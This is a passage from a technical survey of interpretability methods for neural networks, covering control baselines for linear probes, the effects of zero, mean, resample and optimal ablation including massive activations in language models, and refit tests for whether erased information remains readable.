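For example, suppose 100 positives and 100 negatives are written in two templates. Template A contains 80 of the positives and 20 of the negatives, and template B contains the rest. One network's activations encode only the template. Another's encode only the concept, and imperfectly, through one coordinate that is high for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in each template. Ignoring sampling noise, probes on the two networks would score as follows.

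| Measure | Network that records the template | Network that records the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with labels shuffled across all examples | 50% | 50% |
| **Selectivity** | **30 points** | **30 points** |
| Accuracy with labels shuffled within each template | 80% | 61% |
| **Selectivity within templates** | **0 points** | **19 points** |
| AUROC within one template | 0.5 | 0.8 |

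Unlike the ordinary control, shuffling labels within each template distinguishes the networks. Template A still has 80 positives and 20 negatives after the shuffle, so a probe that detects only the template scores as well as before. This control somewhat understates the second network's signal, because the concept is more common in template A and the concept's coordinate therefore helps to predict even the shuffled labels.

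Another option is to give each template one random label, which tests how well a probe can detect the template. This requires many templates. With only two, the random labels match the real association, reverse it or are all the same, so the control is useless.

### Description length

Minimum description length replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, a balanced binary label costs one bit. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels at this price, and both sides train the same probe on it. Each label in the next block then costs

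−log₂ p

bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A probe that memorises needs many examples before its predictions improve, so the early blocks remain expensive.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using the two-layer neural network with low selectivity. It argues that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require tuning the probe.

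An offset also passes this test. Once trained, the probes on both imaginary networks need about 0.72 bits per label, compared with one bit for scrambled labels. The network that records the template could have the shorter total description, because a probe can learn a fixed shift from very few examples.

### Untrained networks, input embeddings and text alone

Another approach is to keep the real labels but train the probe on activations from a copy of the network with random weights, given the same inputs. The baseline score can be high, as it was for Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. Hewitt and Liang treat this baseline as a complement to control tasks. They also cite Zhang and Bowman's 2018 finding that the gap between trained and random representations is easier to see when the probe has less training data.

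Unlike scrambled labels, a baseline probe on an untrained network can reveal an offset, because different templates also give that network different tokens. If the baseline scores close to the probe on the trained network, the trained network's score is not evidence of anything learned in training. A lower baseline doesn't rule out an offset, since training may have made the templates easier to distinguish. If both probes reach 100%, the comparison can't show any difference between the networks.

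An even simpler baseline is the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer combines them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* used them when testing whether models detect a wrong intermediate answer in a chain of arithmetic. Probes on the best layers had an AUROC above 0.98, while the embedding of the last token gave exactly 0.500. The paper concludes that the signal comes from computation, not from the token's identity.

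The last token is the same in the correct and incorrect versions of each prompt, because the wrong number appears earlier, so a probe on the last token's embedding could only score at chance. AUROC rose by between 0.38 and 0.41 after one layer, when the last token can first receive information from the others. The average embedding over the whole prompt would be a fairer baseline, since it includes the wrong number. The paper acknowledges that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label. To address this, it also tested each probe on a type of error absent from its training data.

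A classifier that sees only the text can serve as a baseline for a probe. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the action stays the same and one or two mild words change its moral status, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. A classifier based on word frequencies was 63% accurate, even though both sentences of a pair were always in the training set or both in the test set. A probe has to exceed 63%, rather than the 50% expected by chance, to show that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

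Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three of the four sentence constructions and tested them on the fourth, which shares with them almost none of the words that distinguish the pairs. This is a stronger test than subtracting the text classifier's accuracy, because a probe could beat a classifier that counts single words by detecting another surface feature, such as word order.

### Splitting and scoring by template

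In a random split, examples from the same source usually appear in both the training and test data. Suppose ten websites supply all the positives and ten others all the negatives, and each site has its own offset. The training data then contains all 20 offsets, so the probe can classify the test examples by offset without detecting the concept. A grouped split puts all of a site's examples in either the training data or the test data. The offsets in the test data are then new, and the accuracy of a probe that relied on offsets falls to about chance.

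Grouped splits reveal only artefacts specific to individual sources. If all ten sites with positive examples are forums and all the sites with negative examples are newspapers, the probe can still classify a new site correctly by detecting whether it is a forum.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict from each activation whether the resulting answer was correct. They tested each probe only on questions absent from its training data, because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Mean AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 in one model and 0.80 in the other. If later activations are more likely to produce a correct answer, a probe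 could still succeed on new questions by detecting an activation's position in the chain. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position would reveal this.

Random splits do little harm when the design balances the sources across labels. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect demographic words such as "man" and "woman" (the bias in their title is social bias). Every sentence context appeared with both labels, and random splits raised AUROC by at most 0.011 compared with splits that kept each context together. Hai and Li recommend reporting this gap as an easy way to measure leakage.

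Scoring within each template addresses the offset more directly. Researchers calculate AUROC separately for each template and average the results, so a probe that relies only on the offset scores 0.5, as in the table above. Von Klinski and colleagues used this principle when they ran tests with true and false answers under one character prompt.

Scoring a probe within each template requires both classes in every template. A high score shows that the probe detects something besides the offset, but the probe's direction may still contain the offset.

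### Conditional probing and regressing out nuisance variables

Some nuisance variables, such as text length, take too many values to score the probe separately on each one. Conditional probing instead gives the probe both the nuisance variable and the activation, and measures how much its score improves over that of a probe given only the nuisance variable. Shen and colleagues, who attribute the method to Hewitt and colleagues (2021), give the example of using word identity as the nuisance variable when probing for part of speech.

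In the two-template example, the template alone gives a log loss of 0.72 bits per label. Adding activations from the network that records the template leaves the loss at 0.72, while adding activations from the network that records the concept reduces it to 0.54. Accuracy stays at 80% in both cases, because the template and the concept are equally reliable and no guess beats 50% when they disagree. Adding the concept network's activations raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, so accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison.

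Shen and colleagues also reverse the prediction, using a full set of features to predict activations. They then drop one group of features at a time and measure how much more variance is left unexplained. If dropping the part-of-speech labels makes no difference, those labels explain no variance beyond what the other features explain. Their results suggest that grammatical and lexical features each contribute independently. This method and conditional probing can account only for variables that researchers think to include.

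Researchers can also regress out the nuisance variables before training the probe. They fit a regression that predicts each activation from these variables, then subtract the prediction. If the template is the only nuisance variable, this is the same as subtracting each template's mean activation.

Like any centring, this deletes some genuine signal when a template contains more of one class than the other. Suppose the concept creates a gap D between the classes within each template. If the classes and templates are equal in size, the gap between the class means after the subtraction is

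(1 − r²) D

where r is the correlation between template and label. With the 80/20 split, r is 0.6 and 64% of the gap remains. At r = 0.9 only 19% remains, and at r = 1 there is none. The last case is that of Sahoo and colleagues, whose data had one benchmark for each kind of reasoning.

A better method is to include the label in the regression and subtract only the part attributed to the template. The regression estimates the template's offset by comparing examples of the same class, so subtracting that offset doesn't remove the concept. This method needs templates with examples of both classes, and researchers should fit the regression only on the training data because it uses the labels.

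Deleting the nuisance variable's whole direction from the activations carries a separate risk, since that direction may overlap with the concept's. Hai and Li derive the separation that remains when a probe can't use the nuisance direction at all:

s√(1 − ρ²)

Here s is the original distance between the classes in within-class standard deviations, and ρ measures the overlap between the two directions, from 0 to 1. If s is 3, the best possible AUROC is 0.98 before the deletion. After it, the best possible AUROC is 0.97 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.82 if ρ is 0.9. A drop in the probe's score after the deletion therefore does not prove that the probe relied on the nuisance variable.

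### A control built from the difference between two sets

Sometimes a probe's label is which of two collections a text came from. For example, to test for contamination, where a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, researchers can train a probe to separate the suspect questions from a reference set that the model has not seen. However, the probe will use any difference between the sets.

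*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. WikiMIA, a common test set, contains Wikipedia text from before and after a model's training cut-off. A classifier with no access to the model under test separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 0.855.

Braun first tried subtracting a control classifier's balanced accuracy from the probe's, which gives the excess separability. The control classifier used averaged input embeddings, short character sequences, statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that a separate model assigned to the text.

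In simulations with a surface difference but no memorisation, a test at the 5% level wrongly detected memorisation 3% of the time with 96 control features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger control classifier had more weights to estimate from the same examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, and subtracting that accuracy removed too little from the probe's score.

Braun's solution was to compare layers with each other. If the layers' weights v_ℓ add up to zero, the control classifier's accuracy C cancels:

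Σ v_ℓ (A_ℓ − C) = Σ v_ℓ A_ℓ

where A_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer ℓ. The test then looks for a change across layers. But a surface difference may also be easier to detect in some layers than in others. To estimate this effect, Braun split the reference set into two groups that differ in a surface feature, neither of which the model has seen, and subtracted their profile across layers. In one simulation, this placebo reduced false positives from 72% to 5%.

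The correction has its own sampling error. Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to its training data. Questions that appeared seven times gave p = 0.0075 in one of two tests. Repeating the placebo with different random splits changed the result 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as shuffling the labels did, and including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. Questions that appeared 50 times didn't give a significant result either.

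There is therefore better evidence that the method avoids false positives than that it detects contamination. Braun leaves open whether models have a linear direction for familiar text. The simulations suggest that the test can reliably find differences of about one to two percentage points between the embeddings and the best layer, so these null results don't rule out a smaller effect.

### When a null result means something

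A probe that scores near chance may have had too few examples to do better. Hai and Li calculate how many it needs. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, AUROC on a held-out test set has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUROC at least 1.64σ₀ above 0.5. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the probe's true AUROC must be about 2.49σ₀ above 0.5.

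Cross-validation, which tests on each example in turn, makes the scores more variable. Hai and Li ran their full procedure on noise and found that multiplying σ₀ by 1.4 kept false positives below 5%. The table applies their formulas to balanced test sets.

| Test examples | σ₀ | Lowest significant AUROC | True AUROC needed for 80% power | The same with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
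| 300 | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.616 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.530 | 0.545 | 0.564 |

With 100 examples and cross-validation, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would often fail the test. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't solve this, because it reuses the same examples. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, they found a "significant" signal in 22% to 37% of datasets that contained only noise.

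Power also depends on how many of the texts contain the signal. If a fraction α of them contain a clear demographic word and the rest are uninformative, a perfect probe ranks a positive above a negative whenever at least one of the two contains such a word. Otherwise it has to guess. Its AUROC is therefore

0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

This gives 1 when every text has a demographic word, and 0.755 when 30% do. Across six models and four demographic attributes, Hai and Li measured 1.000 in the first case and 0.67 to 0.73 in the second. Part of the gap between 0.755 and the measured scores comes from training on only 300 examples.

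When only 5% of texts contain the word, even a perfect probe has an AUROC of 0.549. Detecting an effect this small with 80% power takes about 870 held-out examples, or about 1,700 with cross-validation. A test with 300 examples would probably find nothing, even though the model represents every demographic word clearly. These sample sizes are minimums, because a real probe also has to learn its direction from limited data. More flexible probes didn't help at 300 examples, where a small neural network's median AUROC was 0.015 lower than the linear probe's.

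Even with enough examples, a null result applies only to the layer, token and type of probe tested. The information could be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

### Which control detects which artefact

In the table, "partly" means that the control detects some forms of the artefact but can miss others.

| Control | Probe memorises arbitrary labels | Cue in the wording | Offset linked to the label | Related examples in training and test data | Too few examples |
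|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Labels shuffled within each template | yes | no | yes, if templates contain both classes | no | no |
| Description length | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Untrained network | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| Input embeddings averaged over the prompt | no | yes, for vocabulary | partly | no | no |
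| Text-only classifier | no | yes, for the features it uses | partly | no | no |
| Grouped split | partly | partly | only if specific to one source | yes | no |
| AUROC within each template | no | no | yes, if templates contain both classes | no | no |
| Conditional probing | no | yes, for listed variables | yes, for listed variables | no | no |
| Regressing out nuisance variables | no | yes, but may delete signal | yes, but may delete signal | no | no |
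| Placebo split of the reference set | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Power calculation | no | no | no | no | yes |

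## Ablation: replacing a direction's value with zero, its mean or another constant

Good controls can show that a probe detects a concept and not just a template, but researchers need an intervention such as ablation to find out whether the network uses the concept. The result of an ablation depends on which value replaces the original.

### Zero ablation makes two changes

Splitting the activation into the common mean m and the remainder d separates the two changes:

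h_zero = h − (u·d)u − (u·m)u

Subtracting (u·d)u removes the variation along the probe direction u, as mean ablation does. Subtracting (u·m)u also shifts every activation by the same vector.

In the two-coordinate example, coordinate 2 is 1 for negatives and 3 for positives, so its mean is 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0 for every input, and mean ablation sets it to 2. Suppose a unit in a later layer fires whenever coordinate 2 exceeds 0.5. Without ablation, the unit fires for every input, so it can't help distinguish the classes, though other parts of the network may rely on its constant signal. Mean ablation leaves the unit on, but zero ablation switches it off for every input, and the network may then fail. A researcher who saw only that failure could wrongly conclude that the network uses coordinate 2 to distinguish the classes.

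The average squared size of the change gives a rough idea of how much of a zero ablation is just a shift:

average of ‖h − h_zero‖² = (u·m)² + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of u·h across inputs. For coordinate 2 the sum is 4 + 1, so the shift accounts for 80% of it. The problem is worse for a direction computed from only one class. The average positive activation, (10, 3), points in almost the same direction as the common mean, so the shift along it accounts for 99.9% of the sum. If a direction is perpendicular to the common mean, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same, so there is no shift.

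Mean ablation can also introduce a shift if the mean comes from inputs other than those being tested. Suppose researchers average over general text but test on prompts from one template with offset s. The replacement value differs from the prompts' own average by u·s, so the ablation removes the template's offset along u as well as the variation between prompts. To remove only the variation, researchers need to take the mean over the inputs they are testing.

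### How normalisation spreads a shift

A shift along one direction doesn't stay there, because language models rescale each activation before most steps of the computation. The usual method in current models is RMSNorm. Without its learned weights, it is

RMSNorm(h) = √n · h / ‖h‖

where n is the number of coordinates. The length ‖h‖ depends on every coordinate, so changing one coordinate changes the rescaled values of all the others.

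The effect is easiest to see by deleting coordinate 1 of the example, which is 10 for every input.

| | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (10, 3) | (10, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (1.35, 0.41) | (1.41, 0.14) |
| Coordinate 1 set to zero | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

The two classes are now identical, even though coordinate 1 contained no information about them. Its constant value had kept the rescaling from removing the difference in coordinate 2, which is the effect ojorgensen suggested the common mean has. Mean ablation of coordinate 1 changes nothing, because the coordinate is already at its mean.

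A real activation still has thousands of other coordinates after the deletion, so the classes would not usually merge completely, but every remaining coordinate would change in size. GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, so a shift in one coordinate can spread to the others in a second way.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measured case. A massive activation is a single number in the activation vector whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has up to four in a text, which occur in two fixed coordinates at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

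These numbers hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, while an ordinary coordinate is about 0.2 in size. By the formula above, the shift accounts for 99.7% of the change when the largest one is set to zero.

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as normal. The next table shows the effect on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on average accuracy over five benchmarks. Random guessing would give about 40% accuracy on these benchmarks.

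| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| Four values set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| The same values set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| Two values set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| The same values set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

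Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The models therefore need these numbers to be large, but not whatever their small variations might record about the text. A researcher who used only zero ablation could have concluded that four numbers held information essential to almost everything the model does.

Normalisation probably contributes to the collapse. Sun and colleagues found that after rescaling, the activation at one of these tokens has only two distinct non-zero values. Suppose an activation contains the values 2,557 and −1,507, and its other 4,094 values are about 0.3. RMSNorm shrinks each small value to about 0.006. If the two large values are set to zero, RMSNorm enlarges the small ones to about 1, so later layers receive them at about 150 times their usual size.

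The effect of mean ablation also depends on which tokens are averaged. Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with the average for that coordinate at that kind of token. Averaging the coordinate over every token in a 4,096-token text would give roughly 1 or less, because nearly all the other tokens have ordinary values there. Using that average at the first token would be almost the same as zero ablation. In a ten-token prompt, the average would be over 250, and mean ablation would give every ordinary token a massive activation. Researchers can avoid both errors by leaving out the first token or, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does, by computing a separate mean for each token position.

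### What the constants do

A massive activation works as a bias term through attention, the step in which each token takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues found that in later layers most of the weight goes to tokens with massive activations. These tokens contribute almost the same vectors to each token that receives them, and the vectors are very similar from text to text. Attention therefore adds an almost constant vector to each token.

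If the model needs a constant there, supplying one directly should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 model with extra learned vectors in each attention head. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations.

Image models gave similar results. Setting the two largest massive activations in CLIP to zero greatly reduced its accuracy, while setting them to their means had almost no effect. Some versions of DINOv2 have extra learned tokens called registers, which other researchers thought might gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all register activations in every layer with their means over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes, so the registers seem to act mainly as constants.

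In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the large values to one or two early blocks, each of which is half a layer. The middle blocks add hundreds or thousands of times less to the same coordinates, so the values stay nearly constant through most of the network. Blocks near the end then cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

The early block responsible is usually a feed-forward block, the half of a layer that processes each token separately. For each affected coordinate, its output is approximately

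λ (s·x)²

where x is the rescaled activation, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ is a very large number. A token whose activation lies close to s gets large values in all these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Few tokens lie close enough for this to happen.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations arise suddenly in one layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where both the normalisation weights and the feed-forward block amplify the first token. From that layer on, the first token's activation has almost the same direction whatever the input.

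Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified one coordinate in the input to the feed-forward block that has to be large enough, or small enough in some models, for massive activations to appear. This threshold resembles the toy unit's threshold of 0.5. Zeroing a direction that includes this coordinate could prevent massive activations from forming, and the resulting damage would have little to do with the concept the probe detects.

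A model can tolerate a partial loss of these constants. Shi and colleagues set coordinates of the attention input with large normalisation weights to zero, which weakened the influence of the massive activations. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on each of five benchmarks by 0.09 to 0.85 percentage points. By contrast, LLaMA2-7B collapsed when its massive activations were removed entirely.

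Models can also learn to work without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress the massive ones during training without making the model worse at predicting text, although attention still concentrates on a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a similar result from a different change to training. The collapse after zero ablation therefore shows that a trained network depends on a constant, not that language modelling requires one.

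### Resample and optimal ablation

Zero and the mean are only two of the possible replacement values. Let L(a) be the network's average loss when the component along u is fixed at a for every input:

h_a = h − (u·h)u + au

Zero ablation measures L(0) and mean ablation measures L(u·m). Resample ablation takes the replacement from another input chosen at random, so it measures the average of L(a) over the values the component normally takes. Optimal ablation searches for the value of a that minimises L(a).

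In the example, resample ablation gives every input either 1 or 3 in coordinate 2, so the unit with a threshold of 0.5 stays on. The ablation never produces 2, a value no real input has. But a positive example may receive a 1 while its other coordinates still indicate a positive, and the network may never have processed that combination.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways in which replacing a value can harm a network's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the network needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the network treat one input as if it were another, or it may contradict the rest of the activation and produce a state that never occurred in training.

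They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, because each uses a value that doesn't depend on the input and so removes everything the component carries about it. If one of them raises the loss more than another, deletion can't explain the difference. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Any loss above that level must therefore come from spoofing.

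Optimal ablation correctly separates the toy unit that doesn't use the class from a second one that does. The second unit fires when coordinate 2 exceeds 2.5, which normally happens only for positives. With any constant in coordinate 2, it gives the same output for both classes and is wrong for half of the inputs, so the lowest point of its loss curve is a 50% error rate. The unit with a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors with any constant above 0.5.

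Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, and measured loss against the original model's predictions. They also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with most of the prompt, but requires carefully matched sentences and can leak information about the input.

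| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing rather than lost information caused at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation and at least 67% of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation also gave a quite different ranking of the components from counterfactual ablation, so correcting the overall level of damage would not be enough.

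Optimal ablation has a weakness when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of inputs are positive, any constant above 2.5 is optimal for the second toy unit. The unit then fires for every input and is wrong only 10% of the time, although it has lost all information about the class. Researchers can avoid this by testing with equal numbers of inputs from each class.

Li and Janson ablated whole components, so they had to use gradient descent to find the best constant, which consisted of many numbers. Ablating a probe direction requires only one number, so researchers can try a range of values a and plot L(a). If the loss is high at zero but negligible around the mean, the network depends on the constant and not the variation. If the loss is high everywhere, losing the variation causes at least part of the damage.

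### Where zero is gentler, or no different

Replacing values with zero can do less damage than replacing them with their mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, using networks trained to classify small photographs. They ablated increasing numbers of feature maps, which are grids of values that each show where one visual pattern appears. Zero did significantly less damage than the mean, even though they computed a separate mean for each position in the grid. They used zero in the rest of their experiments.

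They don't explain the result, but their networks used ReLU, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. Zero is therefore an ordinary value in these networks, and usually indicates that a pattern is absent. Suppose a unit is 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest. Zero ablation leaves it unchanged for that 90%. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation changes it from 0 to 1 for the same images, as if the pattern were weakly present. Ablating many units this way introduces many such errors at once. The mean is the constant closest to the original values in squared distance, but another constant may do less harm.

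In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. They found little difference between replacing the heads' outputs with zeros and replacing them with their means.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
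| GSM8K (word problems) | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General benchmarks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The results of zero ablation and mean ablation differ by less than the variation between runs. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points. Most of the damage probably came from losing the variation in these five heads' outputs, because mean ablation would have preserved any constant part of those outputs.

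However, Bair and colleagues had excluded the heads most likely to supply a constant, a few "universal" heads in the first two layers that affected many unrelated tasks. Setting just one of these heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics and 63 in programming, and the model often repeated itself. Another directs almost all its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest it may help to concentrate attention there. The published comparison of zero ablation with mean ablation covers only the mathematics heads. Mean ablation of the universal heads would show whether the model needs information from them or only a constant.

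*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found close agreement between zero and mean ablation on a larger scale, ablating sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in five models on six tasks. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 and were also similar in size on average. Ablating the selected components removed an extra 56% of the original accuracy with zero ablation and 59% with mean ablation, compared with ablating random components of the same number and type.

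These averages may agree partly because the damage from ablating random components was subtracted. If zeroing almost any component causes a harmful shift, zeroing the random set causes one too, and the subtraction removes much of the effect. Agreement was weaker for sets of individual neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for two ways of selecting them.

These results are compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B. Replacing a component's value with zero should do much more damage than replacing it with the mean when the component has a large constant part and is normally far from zero, as with massive activations. Zero should do less damage than the mean when it is the component's most common value. The two should have similar effects when the constant part is small or when the network depends mainly on the component's variation.

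### Separating the shift from the variation

Besides zero and mean ablation, the algebra implies a third intervention, which subtracts the constant and keeps the variation:

h_shift = h − (u·m)u

Comparing all three would show the effect of each change on its own. This comparison is derived here from the algebra and isn't an established test. The table applies it to the two toy units, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. An error is an output that differs from the unit's normal output.

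| Intervention | Coordinate 2 for negatives and positives | Errors by the unit that fires above 0.5 | Errors by the unit that fires above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Shift only | −1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Variation only (mean ablation) | 2, 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Both (zero ablation) | 0, 0 | 100% | 50% |

Zero ablation is misleading because it does more harm to the unit that doesn't use the class. Mean ablation distinguishes the two units correctly.

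The shift-only control leaves every difference between inputs intact, so a new probe with its own intercept would classify the shifted activations as well as before. Any damage must therefore come from how later layers respond to the shift, not from information missing at the ablated layer. If shifting alone does about as much damage as zero ablation, the damage from zero ablation is not evidence that the network uses the label.

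It isn't evidence against that conclusion either. The unit with a threshold of 2.5 does use the class, but the shift moves both classes below its threshold. The shift also makes the other unit fire only for positives, so it distinguishes the classes for the first time. Researchers therefore need mean or optimal ablation to test whether the variation matters, and the shift-only control to measure how much harm the constant could have caused.

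Subtracting one result from another doesn't correctly measure how much of the error each change causes. For the unit with a threshold of 0.5, the two changes cause 50% and 0% errors when made separately, but 100% when made together. For the other unit, each change causes 50% errors, and so does the combination. Thresholds, normalisation and attention all respond to the total change in an activation, and accuracy can't keep falling once it reaches chance level.

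The effects do add up in the special case where researchers measure loss against the network's original predictions and the loss rises with the square of the change, at the same rate for every input. The average loss from zero ablation is then proportional to (u·m)² + σ² and equals the sum of the losses from the two separate changes. This can be a good approximation for small changes.

Massive activations are far outside that range. Subtracting only the mean from the largest one in LLaMA2-7B would leave values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 141. These values would still be hundreds of times larger in magnitude than an ordinary coordinate, but their sign would change from text to text. We can't predict how the model would respond from the published results for zero and the mean.

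A shift-only control also addresses a weakness of comparisons with random directions. In an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the common mean's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the mean's length, so zero ablation along that direction causes almost no shift. A probe direction can contain much more of the mean, and may then appear special merely because removing it shifts the activations further. The control subtracts (u·m)u, which shifts the mean by exactly as much as zero ablation of the probe direction.

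If mean ablation does not reduce the network's performance, the network may not need the label, or it may still be able to read the label from other directions.

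## Erasure: whether the information is gone and whether the model needed it

Researchers can check whether the label is still readable after an ablation by training a new probe on the ablated activations, which is called a refit test. If the new probe can predict the label, the ablation didn't remove the information, so the network's performance after the ablation can't show whether it needed that information.

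### What deleting one direction leaves behind

In the two-coordinate example, deleting the direction of the probe w = (−0.2, 1) left the positives at about (10.19, 2.04) and the negatives at about (9.81, 1.96), so a new probe could still separate them.

In general, deleting a unit direction u changes the difference between the class means from Δ to

Δ − (u·Δ)u

This is zero only if u points exactly along Δ. If the angle between them is θ, the remaining gap is ‖Δ‖ sin θ. Here θ is 11°, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.39. A linear probe can still separate the classes because the example has no noise.

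With noisy data, a good probe can point far from Δ, and deleting its direction then leaves a large gap between the class means. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in coordinate 1, but the best probe is (1, 2). If the classes are Gaussian, that probe has an AUROC above 0.999. Deleting (1, 2) still allows a new probe to reach 0.97, while deleting (1, 0) would reduce a new probe to 0.5.

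The new probe needs an intercept. After the deletion in the two-coordinate example, both classes lie on one line through zero, at distances of 10.39 and 10.00. A probe without an intercept scores both classes with the same sign, so its accuracy is 50% even though it can still rank them perfectly. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the label was gone.

A network may also store the same label twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example h = (y, y), with a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the label from the second. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second. The label is still available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network could work without the label.

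### Jiang's refit tests

Jiang trained small networks to track a running quantity. In Parity, the quantity is whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd or even. In S₃, it is the combined result of successive rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. In Dyck-2, it is the number of open brackets, from 0 to 10. The probes predicted the same quantity that the network had learned to output.

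The networks were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. Jiang trained each design on each task from four different random seeds, which gave 60 networks.

After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. For Mamba on Parity, average accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Deleting every direction the original probe used (up to ten on Dyck-2) didn't remove the information about the label either.

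Deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy on Dyck-2 by close to a third. On Parity and S₃, the paper's main text reports losses of 0% to 4.9%, but an appendix lists losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on Parity, so it is unclear how small the effect was. Whatever their size, these losses can't show whether the networks needed the label, because new probes could still recover it after the deletion.

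Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Train a linear probe for the label.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new probe does no better than chance, or until a limit on the number of directions.

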